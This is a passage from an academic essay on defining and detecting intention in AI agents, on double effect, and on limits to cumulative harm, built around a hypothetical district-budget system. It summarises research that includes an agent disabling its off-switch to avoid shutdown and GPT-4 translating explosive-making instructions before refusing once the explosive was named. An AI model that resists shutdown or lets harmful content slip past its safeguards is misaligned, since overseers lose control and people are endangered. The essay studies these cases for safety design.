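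Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding what an agent intends, which requires searching for the right set of outcomes, is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. If so, it is probably harder than checking whole plans, which is co-NP-complete. They expect few outcomes to matter in practice, and the problem becomes tractable if the sets are limited to a fixed maximum size. But a checker limited to sets of at most nine outcomes would miss the system that intends all ten losses.

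### Policies and settings

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, extend the definition to policies. They treat the choice of a policy as one decision and leave models with several decisions to later work.

They also correct a fault in the earlier account. Consider a program that recommends videos, with the goal of keeping its user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible outcome for the program, although it can't influence whether this happens. Because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look for the best possible outcome, their definition implies that the program intends the user to "watch" only by falling asleep.

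Ward and colleagues avoid this by considering outcomes in particular settings, where a setting fixes everything that chance decides. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy and $\hat\pi$ an alternative. The agent intends the outcomes $Y$ in the settings $W$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

and neither $Y$ nor $W$ contains more than the inequality needs. The subscript on the right means that, in the settings $W$, the outcomes in $Y$ are those that $\pi$ would have produced. Suppose that a factory might close and drive away half of the district's residents whatever the system does. A system that wants the decline then intentionally causes it only in the settings where the factory stays open.

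Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to something it values. A checker can therefore clear a system quickly, without calculating any utilities, if no such path exists. For example, the district system doesn't intend the population's decline if nothing it values depends on the population. If something it values does depend on the population, that alone doesn't prove that it intends the decline.

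Applying these definitions requires knowing what the agent values and believes. Ward and colleagues therefore add a test based on behaviour alone, under which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone else guarantees that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adapts optimally to changes in its environment and departs from its usual policy only for a strict gain.

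### Tests on trained systems

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs through a level to collect a coin, normally at the far right. Other researchers had trained one agent on such levels and then placed the coin in front of it. The agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had never intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level once the coin was in front of it, so it passed the test for intending to get the coin.

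In principle, the test has to cover every set of outcomes that might together explain the agent's behaviour, which Ward and colleagues consider infeasible. They say the first result shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself. The simple test has the same weakness, since a tester who guaranteed the district's losses one at a time would find no intention in a system that wanted all ten.

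They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call an ambulance. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended the user to get help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting at bananas once the user had mentioned one, but continued if the user said "apple" instead. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the user towards "monkey", so the test also detected an intended means.

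Another case is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. With a language model, a tester can't easily guarantee an outcome without also changing what the model attends to. Telling the district system that the population will halve anyway might make it cautious about cuts it would otherwise have made.

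Developers can also train a model on the doctrine itself. For *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four "constitutions", lists of principles for training a model. Article V of their deontological constitution is the doctrine of double effect, although it doesn't define what counts as a means or require a proportionate good.

Del Pinal and colleagues had a large model criticise and rewrite answers to harmful requests according to each constitution, then used the results to train Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023. Before this training, more than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. All four constitutions made it much safer, and the deontological version did about as well as the consequentialist one. The researchers also asked the models whether they endorsed 360 statements about ethics. The deontological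 models agreed with utilitarian statements less than the others.

Neither measure shows whether a model applies Article V. A model can refuse to help with harassment and endorse strict moral rules without treating intended harm differently from foreseen harm. The training also used all ten articles of the constitution together, so the results can't isolate the effect of Article V. A more direct experiment would give the model pairs of plans in which the same harm is a means in one plan and a side effect in the other, then guarantee the harm and see which plans the model drops.

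### Intention without planning

A model-free reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, without a model for predicting what its actions will do. After training, it looks up an action for each situation. It may seem strange to attribute intentions to such an agent, because it never plans ahead.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, compare the behavior of these agents with System 1, psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. People often act from habit, and many philosophers accept that such actions can be intentional. Ashton and Franklin also rely on Antony Duff's legal definition, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't mention planning. The reward can stand in for the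 desire, and the training that made rewarded actions more likely can stand in for the belief.

Ashton and Franklin admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. They offer another of Duff's tests, under which people intend an effect if their action would be a failure without it. Many of these agents estimate the reward they can expect from each situation, so one could look for outcomes whose reward falls short of the estimate.

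In their view, the agent can't explain its own intentions, and it may count as intentional only in combination with the environment where it was trained. That environment also matters for the behavioural test. Suppose a district system observes only the year and the list of open services, and it learned to close services because smaller districts balanced their budgets in its training simulations. If someone guarantees that the population will halve, the system's observations don't change, so it makes the same cuts and appears not to intend the decline. A fairer test would retrain it in simulations where the population halves whatever it does. If it then learned to keep the services open, the decline was its reason for closing them.

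### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, measures how strongly a policy pushes towards an outcome. This requires a model of the environment with all its probabilities, but no knowledge of what the agent values. For each state $s$, a program calculates the probability of eventually reaching the outcome under the agent's policy, $P_\pi$, under the policy that makes it most likely, $P_{\max}$, and under the one that makes it least likely, $P_{\min}$. These give two numbers:

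$$\sigma(s)=P_{\max}(s)-P_{\min}(s),\qquad \rho_\pi(s)=\frac{P_\pi(s)-P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s)-P_{\min}(s)}$$

Agency, $\sigma$, is how much the agent could change the likelihood of the outcome. The intention quotient, $\rho$, is 1 if the agent makes the outcome as likely as it can and 0 if it makes the outcome as unlikely as it can.

One state proves little, so Cano Córdoba combines the quotients from a series of states, giving more weight to those where the agent could make more difference:

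$$\rho_\pi(S)=\frac{\sum_{s\in S}\sigma(s)\,\rho_\pi(s)}{\sum_{s\in S}\sigma(s)}$$

The agency of the series is the plain average of $\sigma$. An agent counts as committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high while the outcome is neither out of reach nor practically certain.

In the main experiment, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a wet road after a parked truck has blocked the view. Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit pedestrians when it got the chance. He required an agency score of at least 0.5 for any verdict, and a quotient of at least 0.75 for evidence of intention. The collision alone gave a quotient of 0.73 but an agency score of only 0.18, too low for a verdict. He then varied the puddle, the truck's position in the line of sight and the pedestrian's caution. With 20 such variations, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the agency score to 0.50, just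 enough to count as evidence of intention. A cautious car had a quotient of 0.14. A reckless car that ignored pedestrians had a quotient of 0.53 even after 100 scenarios, so its result was inconclusive.

In one form of the delayed district case, a winter is certain to come and closed services can't reopen. In each of the first six years, the system could still prevent the decline by stopping, but its policy makes the decline certain, so the agency and the quotient are both 1. From the seventh year, six services are closed and the decline is inevitable, so the agency is 0 and those years have no weight. Over the ten years of cuts, the quotient is 1 and the agency is 0.6, which counts as evidence that the system intends the decline.

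All three systems have this policy, so a system that aims only at the savings gets the same score as the other two. The quotient measures how likely the agent makes an outcome, and a foreseen side effect can be as certain as an intended end. The reckless car scored lower than the murderous one because it drove differently. Distinguishing the district systems would require scenarios where they behave differently, such as one where the council forbids a sixth closure but the system could still drive residents away by other means.

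Slow harm also lowers the average agency. If the series continues until the population reaches 5,000 in year 32, the system can make a difference in only 6 of the 32 years. The average agency then drops to 0.19, which is too low for any verdict.

Cano Córdoba claims only to find evidence of intentional behaviour, since his method doesn't model what the agent believes. A car that misreads a speed limit of 30 as 80 would appear to speed on purpose. He thinks the result is still useful, because that car is as dangerous to other people on the road as one that speeds on purpose.

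### Which alternatives count

Both the counterfactual definitions and the quotient depend on the alternatives the analyst chooses for comparison. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man chooses between two jobs with the same pay and takes the one that will impress his girlfriend instead of the one that will please his parents. Compared with not working, he intends to earn money and to impress her, but compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her. People talk about intentions this way too, so the example is not very worrying.

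In the district, the same freedom can hide an intended harm. Suppose that a system values each saving at 1 and the decline, in the threshold or delayed version, at 20, so that all ten cuts are worth 30 to it. Compared with making no cuts, it intends both the savings and the decline, since it would give up the programme only if it could have all of them anyway. But the first nine cuts also cause the decline and are worth 29. Compared with those nine, the ten cuts add only the tenth saving, so on this comparison the system doesn't intend the decline.

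Including both alternatives doesn't help, because the tenth saving alone is still enough to make nine cuts as good as ten, so no minimal set contains the decline. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found a similar problem in the case of a philanthropist who funds schools and clinics, so they don't compare an action with every alternative by default. They suggest comparing it with the default action, such as doing nothing, and sometimes with the action that society considers right.

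A poorly chosen comparison can also imply that a system intends harm it is trying to limit. Suppose a system dislikes the population decline but accepts it for the sake of the savings, and pays 0.5 for a bus service that keeps the population at 5,000 instead of 2,500. It would cancel the bus if a population of 5,000 were guaranteed. Compared with making the cuts without a bus, it therefore counts as intending a population of 5,000, although it was trying to limit the decline.

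For double effect, a sensible rule is to compare a policy only with policies that avoid the harm. In the district, these are the policies with five cuts or fewer. Under this rule, the system with the bus doesn't intend the decline, but the system that values the decline at 20 does. The drawback is that finding the policies that avoid the harm can be a difficult planning problem.

### Whether preferences settle intentions

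Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argued that intentions can't be inferred from utilities alone. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can still distinguish the pair's ordinary self-driving car from their dog-killing one if the cars' own preferences differ. Suppose a person's death has a utility of −100 for both cars, and a dog's death has a utility of −1 for the ordinary car and +5 for the dog-killing car. If the person were certain to survive, the ordinary car would swerve away from the dog, so it hits the dog only to save the person. The dog-killing car would still hit the dog. It would change course only if the person's survival and the dog's death were both certain, so it intends both.

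If the two cars had the same preferences, beliefs and options, they would have to have the same intentions under the definition. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would object because of examples like winning a million dollars. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly agree, and say that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win.

A more serious difficulty is that the same preferences can lead to different verdicts depending on which variables a programmer chooses. In Thomson's loop case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first use separate variables for the trolley hitting the workman and for his death. The bystander then intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, the bystander intends the death. They think the second model suits someone who can't imagine the hit and the death separately, but this raises the problem of closeness again.

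The planning task for the district has a similar flaw, because it assigns the value of the savings directly to the number of closed services. Suppose a system values ten closures at 10 and the decline at 20, and running the programme reduces the total value by 0.5, to 29.5. If only the decline were certain, making no cuts would be worth 20. If the closures were certain, the decline would follow from them, and making no cuts would be worth 30. Guaranteeing the closures is therefore enough to make no cuts the better option, so no minimal set contains the decline, and the system doesn't intend the decline even though it values it most.

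Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the same problem with a student who wants good grades both for their own sake and for the job they lead to. They solve it by separating the grades from the sense of accomplishment they give the student. In the district, the programmer would need one variable for the closures and another for the savings. The savings and the decline then form a minimal set, and the system intends both.

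## Limiting total harm whatever the agent intends

A verdict about a system's intentions can depend on which alternatives, variables and environment the analyst chooses. A limit on accumulated harm avoids this problem because it applies whatever the system's motive. The district council could decide how much harm the system may cause over ten years, add up the harm from its cuts, and block any cut that would take the total over the limit.

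Some people would see a limit on total harm only as a way to avoid the difficulty of establishing intentions. Others think that intention is irrelevant to what an agent may do, and if they are right, nothing is lost by leaving it out of the limit.

### The case against intention

In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) thinks critics have probably made double effect a minority view among moral philosophers. Many of these critics are consequentialists, but he mainly answers two who aren't, Thomson and T. M. Scanlon.

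Thomson imagines a pilot in a just war who asks whether he may bomb a military site next to a children's hospital. A tactical bomber would want to destroy the site and foresee the children's deaths, while a terror bomber would want the deaths because they would frighten the enemy into surrendering. The bombs, the deaths and the victory are the same in both cases. A believer in double effect would have to tell the pilot that the answer depends on his intention. Thomson finds it absurd that the pilot should decide by examining his own mind instead of the facts about the war.

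In Thomson's second example, Alfred wants his sick wife to die and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is surely permissible for Alfred to give it to her.

Scanlon argues that agents can choose what to do but not what to see as a reason. Suppose a woman saves a man she hates only because his heir, her political opponent, would spend the inheritance on his campaign. She can't simply decide to care about the man, so if she may not save him for her actual reason, she may not save him at all. Clearly she may save him, so she may do so for that reason.

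McMahan replies that people usually work out whether an act is permissible before they form an intention, so nobody has to examine their intentions first. A terror bomber who already has his plan can ask whether he may bomb for that reason, and the answer is no. In Alfred's case, McMahan distinguishes what is permissible given the facts from what is permissible given Alfred's beliefs. The woman's motive is unattractive but not wrongful, since there is nothing wrong with limiting an opponent's funds.

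McMahan also tries to show that Scanlon's argument proves too much. Suppose someone could save a stranger at almost no sacrifice to himself, but his only reason to do so is the stranger's need, which means nothing to him. If he can't choose to act for that reason, Scanlon's argument seems to imply that he may let the stranger die.

McMahan most wants to preserve the moral difference between terrorism and just war. Scanlon explains this difference by saying that an attack may kill civilians only if it brings a military advantage. McMahan describes a third bomber, whose enemy will surrender if support for the war falls too low in a referendum. This bomber wins by killing enough of the war's supporters. McMahan argues that Scanlon has no good reason to forbid this, though most people would. A limit on the number of deaths would treat all three bombers alike.

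But McMahan's own view is compatible with such limits. He thinks that a commander may send a skilled terror bomber on a justified mission if the only well-meaning pilot would probably miss the target. The commander's main concern is the harm, and the pilot is responsible for his own intentions. A council that supervises a software system is in a similar position. McMahan would also save 101 people from accidental falls rather than 100 from murder, but he assumes that the murderer will be locked up afterwards. A district system that is aiming for the decline, however, would still run the services and could find other ways to cause it.

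Judgements of intention are also easy to bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. A reviewer who dislikes the cuts might therefore decide that the system intended the decline, but that dislike is less likely to affect a count of residents.

### Harms too small to notice

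A limit on total harm works only if small harms count towards it. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has the best-known example of harms that seem too small to count. A thousand torturers used to have one victim each. Each torturer turned up the current in a thousand tiny steps, none of which the victim could feel, until the victim was in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns up the current by one step for all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought the torturers still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people.

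Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), argued that at least one torturer's press must make a noticeable difference. If the victim reports no pain at the first setting and severe pain at the last, his report must change between two neighbouring settings. No torturer knows whether his press will cause that change, so each must consider the small chance that he will do noticeable harm.

Julia Nefsky replied that a change in the victim's answer from one setting to the next doesn't prove that the two settings feel different. Words for degrees of pain are vague, like "heap", so a victim who has to answer at every setting must change his answer somewhere in the unclear range.

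This disagreement matters for a program that rounds small harms to zero. On Kagan's view, the rounding is a mistake at every step. Suppose one of the ten cuts will start a decline with a harm of 4, and each cut is equally likely to do so. Each has an expected harm of 0.4, so rounding every cut to zero leaves out the full expected harm of 4. On Parfit's view, a program that evaluates only single acts is mistaken even if it rounds nothing. It has to evaluate the acts together and round afterwards, if at all. If Nefsky is right, even exact figures for the separate steps may not add up to the total harm, and the program has to measure the final condition directly, for instance by asking the victims how much pain they are in.

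The gradual version of the district case is easier. A clerk can count the 25 people lost each year even though nobody notices the loss, so it is wrong to put each year's harm at zero. Nefsky's objection would matter more if the harm were loneliness, which has no obvious unit.

### Choosing a baseline

A program that measures harm also needs a baseline, the state of the world with which it compares the actual one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines for reinforcement learning agents. At every step, the agent receives its reward minus a penalty:

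$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent also incurs a penalty for changes it didn't cause. In one toy environment, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt because the starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten it. A district system with this baseline might try to stop residents from moving away for a new job.

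Another baseline is the world if the agent had never acted. Comparing against it counts the combined effect of all ten cuts, however small each is. But this baseline can lead to what Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. For example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks, then puts the vase back because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Similarly, a system that earned a reward for saving a clinic from closure might close it afterwards.

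*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized only once for each action, so it has no reason to undo what it has done. However, this method has difficulty with delayed harm. In the paper's example, an agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch immediately has a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waits can still disable it at the next step. Staying on forever is worth 250 with the discount factor used in the paper's experiments.

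The remedy is a rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing from then on. In the district, a rollout leaves out all later cuts, even if the system has already planned them, so the system is penalized for the whole decline at the sixth cut. But the rollout has to be long enough. Turner and colleagues' planning agents looked nine steps ahead. A nine-year rollout from the sixth cut would include the hard winter in year 12 but not the population of 5,000 in year 32.

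Krakovna and colleagues' penalty measures how many other states the agent can no longer reach, or can reach only more slowly. Turner and colleagues' penalty measures changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Neither measures harm directly, so nobody has to list the possible harms in advance. In one gridworld, Turner and colleagues' method needed only five randomly generated goals to prevent the side effect. But it penalises gains as well as losses, so it could penalise the system as much for reopening a clinic as for closing one.

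Doing nothing can also cause harm. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing. If the penalty is measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to it. Likewise, if the district's service contracts lapsed unless the system renewed them, closing a service would carry no penalty.

These experiments used very small environments. Turner later reported in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that his method scales to complex ones. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes replacing "doing nothing" with a safe default that a contract fixes for each action, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. The operator can't change the default after seeing what an action will cost.

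### Adding harm across people

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure harm to a person against a default utility $d$, the level that the person can reasonably expect. If an action leads to outcome $o$, and an alternative would have led to $o'$, the harm is

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(d,u(o'))-u(o)\big)$$

provided that the action caused $o$ rather than $o'$. The program uses the alternative that makes this number largest. In their example, a waiter can expect a tip of \$20, but Alice has only \$5 in cash. If she leaves \$1, she harms him by the value of \$4, because she couldn't have given him more than \$5.

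For the ten cuts, the result depends on which groups of cuts the program tests. Take the delayed version with one variable per cut, and suppose residents can expect a stable district. As before, no single cut causes the decline, but any five together do. All ten together don't count as a cause, because the definition excludes causes with superfluous parts. A program that tested only the single cuts and all ten together would therefore find no harm, even though each of the 252 possible groups of five causes all of it.

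Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action instead. In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, and another cures 80% and kills the rest, so 80% survive under either. If the default is no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms 10%. Beckers and colleagues also count patients who die under the first treatment but would have survived under the second, so their figures are 16% and 20%. Richens and colleagues object that this compares doctors with the best possible choice in every case. Beckers and colleagues reply that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. A council has to choose between these ways of counting harm when it judges a system that lets a failing clinic close.

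The simplest way to measure total harm is to add up the harms to each person. But if a headache counts as any harm at all, enough headaches add up to more harm than one premature death, which many people find hard to accept. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty if the average harm in some group exceeds the overall average by a set amount. The group can be a single person, such as the one who dies. If the penalty is large enough, the death outweighs the headaches, even though each headache still counts as a harm.

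The penalty could also matter in the district. A harm of 4 spread across 10,000 residents is 0.0004 per person. If it all fell on 500 people in one outlying village, it would be 0.008 each. But whoever builds the model has to list the groups in advance, so they would need to think of including the village.

In another example, Beckers and colleagues do round small risks to zero. Driving at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. People still prefer the faster car, and one can model this by giving such small probabilities no weight. Over a billion trips, though, the faster cars would kill about 1,000 people and the slower ones about 500, yet the weighted harm of the deaths would be zero for both. Beckers and colleagues offer the weights as a description of how people react, and add that policy-makers also have to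 consider how people ought to react.

### Step caps and total budgets

Once a program has a number for the harm of each action, it can limit each number separately or limit their sum. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives both forms:

$$c(s_t,a_t)\le\tau_t\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le B$$

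A step cap limits the harm $c$ from one action to at most $\tau_t$, and a budget $B$ limits the expected total harm under policy $\pi$.

Suppose that the district system makes as many cuts as it can under either a step cap of 0.5 or a total budget of 2:

| How the decline arises | Total harm of ten cuts | Cuts under the step cap | Cuts under the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ten equal parts | 4 | 10 | 5 |
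| In ten equal parts | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| With the sixth cut | 4 or 20 | 5 | 5 |
| After a hard winter, counted at the sixth cut | 4 or 20 | 5 | 5 |
| After a hard winter, counted when people leave | 4 or 20 | 10 | 10 |

A step cap misses the slow decline in the first row because each of the ten cuts has a harm of 0.4, so all of them pass. The cap can also miss the larger harm of 20 if the system closes each service in five stages, which splits the harm into fifty steps of 0.4 each. The budget doesn't have this weakness, since smaller steps still add up to the same total.

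A simple rule could also set the step cap by dividing the remaining budget by the number of years left. With a budget of 2, the cap is 0.2 in year 1 and doesn't reach 0.4 until year 6. The system then makes five cuts in years 6 to 10. That is as many as the budget alone would allow, but the delay gives the council more time to notice a mistake.

In the last row, the budget fails because the program counts the harm only when people leave, after the system has finished its cuts. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a method that could help. It treats the remaining budget as part of the state, calculates in advance whether that budget is enough to finish safely, and rules out actions that would leave too little. If closed services can't reopen, a sixth closure makes a harm of at least 4 unavoidable, so a program using this method would block it even though nobody has left yet.

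A budget for expected harm can also allow a disaster if it is unlikely enough. In an example from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), a policy causes no harm in 90 of 100 episodes and a harm of 100 in each of the other ten. The average harm is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten causes four times the budgeted harm. Similarly, a programme with a 10% chance of causing a harm of 20 in the district has an expected harm of 2 and just passes, but it won't be repeated enough times for the harm to average out. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reviews stricter methods, including some for limits that must hold at every step with probability 1.

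Chen's proposal puts a price on each action from a running total. Let $\Phi(n)$ be the harm to be expected once $n$ services are closed. The next closure costs $\Phi(n+1)-\Phi(n)$, and the prices of all ten cuts add up to

$$\sum_{n=0}^{9}\big(\Phi(n+1)-\Phi(n)\big)=\Phi(10)-\Phi(0)$$

The system pays the same total however it divides the programme. Chen proves this only within one "underwriting boundary", which specifies whose actions count together and over what period. If two contractors with separate boundaries each closed five of the ten services, neither would reach a sixth closure, so neither would pay anything, although the district would decline. A budget that reset each year would also allow all ten cuts in the first row of the table. Chen suggests combining parties under common control and using rolling time windows, but a ten-year programme needs a window of at least ten years.

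### What the limit allows and forbids

The table has no column for motives because they don't affect the results. In its first row, a system whose goal is to reduce the number of residents can make five cuts and drive away 2,500 people without exceeding the budget. It can choose the five cuts most likely to make people leave, as long as this doesn't raise the program's count of harm. Double effect would forbid every one of those cuts, at least if the checker had information about the system's goal.

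The budget also forbids cuts that double effect would allow. A system that aims only for the savings has to stop after five cuts too, although each of the other five would save 1 unit and cause a harm of 0.4. The district therefore loses a net benefit of 3 units. Unlike F2, the clause on net utility, a budget limits harm regardless of the benefits. After five cuts the budget is used up, so the system couldn't close a road during a flood, even if the closure would save fifty lives and cause a harm of only 0.1.

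A higher budget would allow the road closure, but it would also let a system that intends the decline do more harm. In Chen's proposal, an action that exceeds the budget can go to a human for approval. That person would have to consider the benefits and could also ask about the system's reasons for acting, so intention may matter again at that stage.

Another compromise, in keeping with the weaker, secular version of double effect, would count intended harm more heavily. If it counted double, each cut in the first row would count as 0.8 for a system that intends the decline. That system would have to stop after two cuts, while one that intends only the savings could still make five. The council would therefore need to know which of these its system intends.

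## Does each step share the intention of the plan?

A council that counts intended harm double has to decide, for each cut, whether the system intended harm. Suppose the system closes a library in year 1 as the first step towards halving the population. Is the closure innocent even though the plan is bad, or does its purpose make the closure bad too?

People would ordinarily condemn the closure for its purpose, as they would condemn buying rope in order to tie up a hostage. If the system makes every cut in order to bring about the decline, a doctrine that judges single acts can be used to condemn each cut for its end. DCEC can't be used this way, because it has one formula for the closure and another for the intended decline, and nothing to connect them. F3b can therefore only test whether the closure starts the decline. A checker could avoid this mistake by connecting each act to its end,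 while still judging acts one at a time.

The reverse inference is much weaker. A system that intends ten cuts and knows what they will do together need not intend the result.

### From the plan to its steps

In his discussion of self-defence, Aquinas wrote that moral acts take their kind, or "species", from what the agent intends and not from what lies outside the intention. The passage, which *What have I done?* quotes in Latin, also describes acts that are wrong only because of their motive. A soldier fighting the enemy is permitted to intend to kill, because he does so for the public good, but he sins if private passion moves him.

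Elizabeth Anscombe's best-known example, from *Intention* (1957), is close to the district case. A man pumps water into the cistern of a house, and someone has contaminated the source with a poison that builds up unnoticed, so no single stroke of the pump does noticeable harm. If he means to kill the people inside, then moving his arm, working the pump, filling the cistern and poisoning the household are one action under four descriptions, and he intends it under all of them. If he knows about the poison but only wants his wages, he doesn't intend to poison anyone.

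Anscombe also denied that agents can choose the most flattering description of their intentions. The circumstances and the chosen means, she wrote, "dictate what descriptions of your intention you must admit". *What have I done?* builds on this to argue that intentions are usually visible in what people do. Because different intentions can produce the same movements, the paper looks for evidence in the rest of a person's conduct. A council would have to look for the same kind of evidence about the ten cuts.

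Bratman's (1987) planning theory explains how the steps of a plan come to share its purpose. In this theory, intentions are parts of plans, which are usually incomplete. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he calls people "planning creatures" who often settle in advance what they will do. A system might decide in year 1 to halve the population without deciding which services to close. When it later picks the clinic, the intention to close the clinic fills a gap in the plan, and it is part of the plan only because it serves the goal of halving the population.

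Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, lists three roles that Bratman gives to intentions. An intention poses the problem of how to carry it out, rules out conflicting options, and normally leads the agent to try. A system that intends the decline has to find ways to cause it and can't consistently plan a free bus service that would keep everyone in the district. A system that merely foresees the decline doesn't have to find ways to cause it and could accept the bus service.

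Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, makes the agent's action plan part of the doctrine of double effect. The plan contains an end and the things the agent will do for its sake. Whatever fulfils part of the plan is the agent's accomplishment. Other effects aren't accomplishments, even if the agent foresees them, because the action would have succeeded just as well without them. For example, when Marcus kills Cicero, worms feed on the body, but feeding them isn't Marcus's accomplishment.

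In Pruss's version, causing a basic evil makes an action intrinsically wrong if and only if the agent accomplishes that evil in the action. A basic evil is something bad in itself, such as a death. Pruss leaves proportion out of the principle because he is looking for actions that are wrong whatever their benefits. A disproportionate side effect can still make an action wrong, though not intrinsically wrong.

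Pruss prefers accomplishment to intention because of cases like this one. A magnate will give billions to famine relief if you shoot the first mammal you see in his zoo, and that mammal is the zookeeper. If you shoot him, you accomplish the death of a human being, even though you could claim that you intended only to kill a mammal, since his being human had nothing to do with your reasons.

In another case, a chief executive tells a subordinate to do whatever it takes to win a contract, and the subordinate bombs a competitor's offices. The bombing fills in a detail that the executive's plan left open, so she has accomplished it, although she neither intended nor expected it. The hard winter in the delayed version of the district case plays the same role as the subordinate. If the system plans to close services and let the population fall by whatever process follows, it accomplishes the decline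 even though no cut starts it. Pruss's principle would also apply to a system that plans to balance the budget by any process, if the budget balances because people have gone. Someone who looked only at the planner's goal would miss that case, because the goal doesn't include the decline.

Whether the principle applies depends on what the decline consists of. Early deaths are basic evils, but families moving to the next town probably aren't.

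The checker has to give its verdict in year 1, before the system has accomplished any decline. To cover unfinished and failed actions, Pruss adds that it is wrong to try to do wrong, whether or not the agent believes that success would be wrong. If the library closure is part of an attempt to halve the population through early deaths, it is already wrong in year 1, and it stays wrong if the council stops the programme in year 4. One could object that the first closure is only preparation, which might make it less serious but would hardly make it innocent.

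None of this rules out causing harm as a side effect. Pruss argues that a bomber who destroys a military site accomplishes the explosion but not the civilian deaths it causes, because a cause is not the same thing as its effect. Likewise, a system that wants only the savings accomplishes the ten closures but not the resulting decline. The same reasoning would excuse the shove on the footbridge, where the agent accomplishes only that the man's body absorbs the trolley's energy. Pruss instead condemns the shove because the agent accomplishes a grave danger to an innocent person who hasn't consented to it.

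### From the steps to the plan

Can one argue in the other direction, from ten intended closures to an intended decline? Write $I\phi$ for "the agent intends that $\phi$", $c_1$ to $c_{10}$ for the closures and $d$ for the decline. The argument needs two principles:

1. Intentions combine, or "agglomerate": from $Ic_1,\dots,Ic_{10}$ it follows that $I(c_1\wedge\dots\wedge c_{10})$.
2. Intentions extend to known consequences: if the agent also knows that the ten closures lead to $d$, it follows that $Id$.

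Agglomeration is plausible. Someone who intends to spend Monday in Paris and also intends to spend it in Rome has made a mistake that shows up only when we combine the two intentions. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, adopt the principle, though they mention the objection that it would combine everything an agent intends into one huge intention.

But agglomeration combines only intentions that an agent has at the same time. A system that decides every January on one more cut never intends ten cuts at once. In year 6 it intends one cut and has a record of five earlier ones, so the argument fails at the first principle.

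The second principle is worse because, as with DCEC, adding it would erase the distinction between intended and foreseen effects. For example, a patient who has a tooth filled knowing it will hurt would count as intending the pain.

Khaitovich and Özgün reject even a weaker principle, on which an agent who intends one thing also intends whatever she knows to be equivalent to it. In their example, a citizen intends to pay her taxes and knows that the monarch always spends tax money on ceremonies. Her taxes get paid exactly when they go towards ceremonies, but she doesn't intend to fund them.

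Their own logic ties intentions to a decision problem, the question of what to do that the agent is trying to answer. Its restricted principle is

$$\boxplus(\psi\to\phi)\to\big((I\psi\wedge I\overline{\phi})\to I\phi\big)$$

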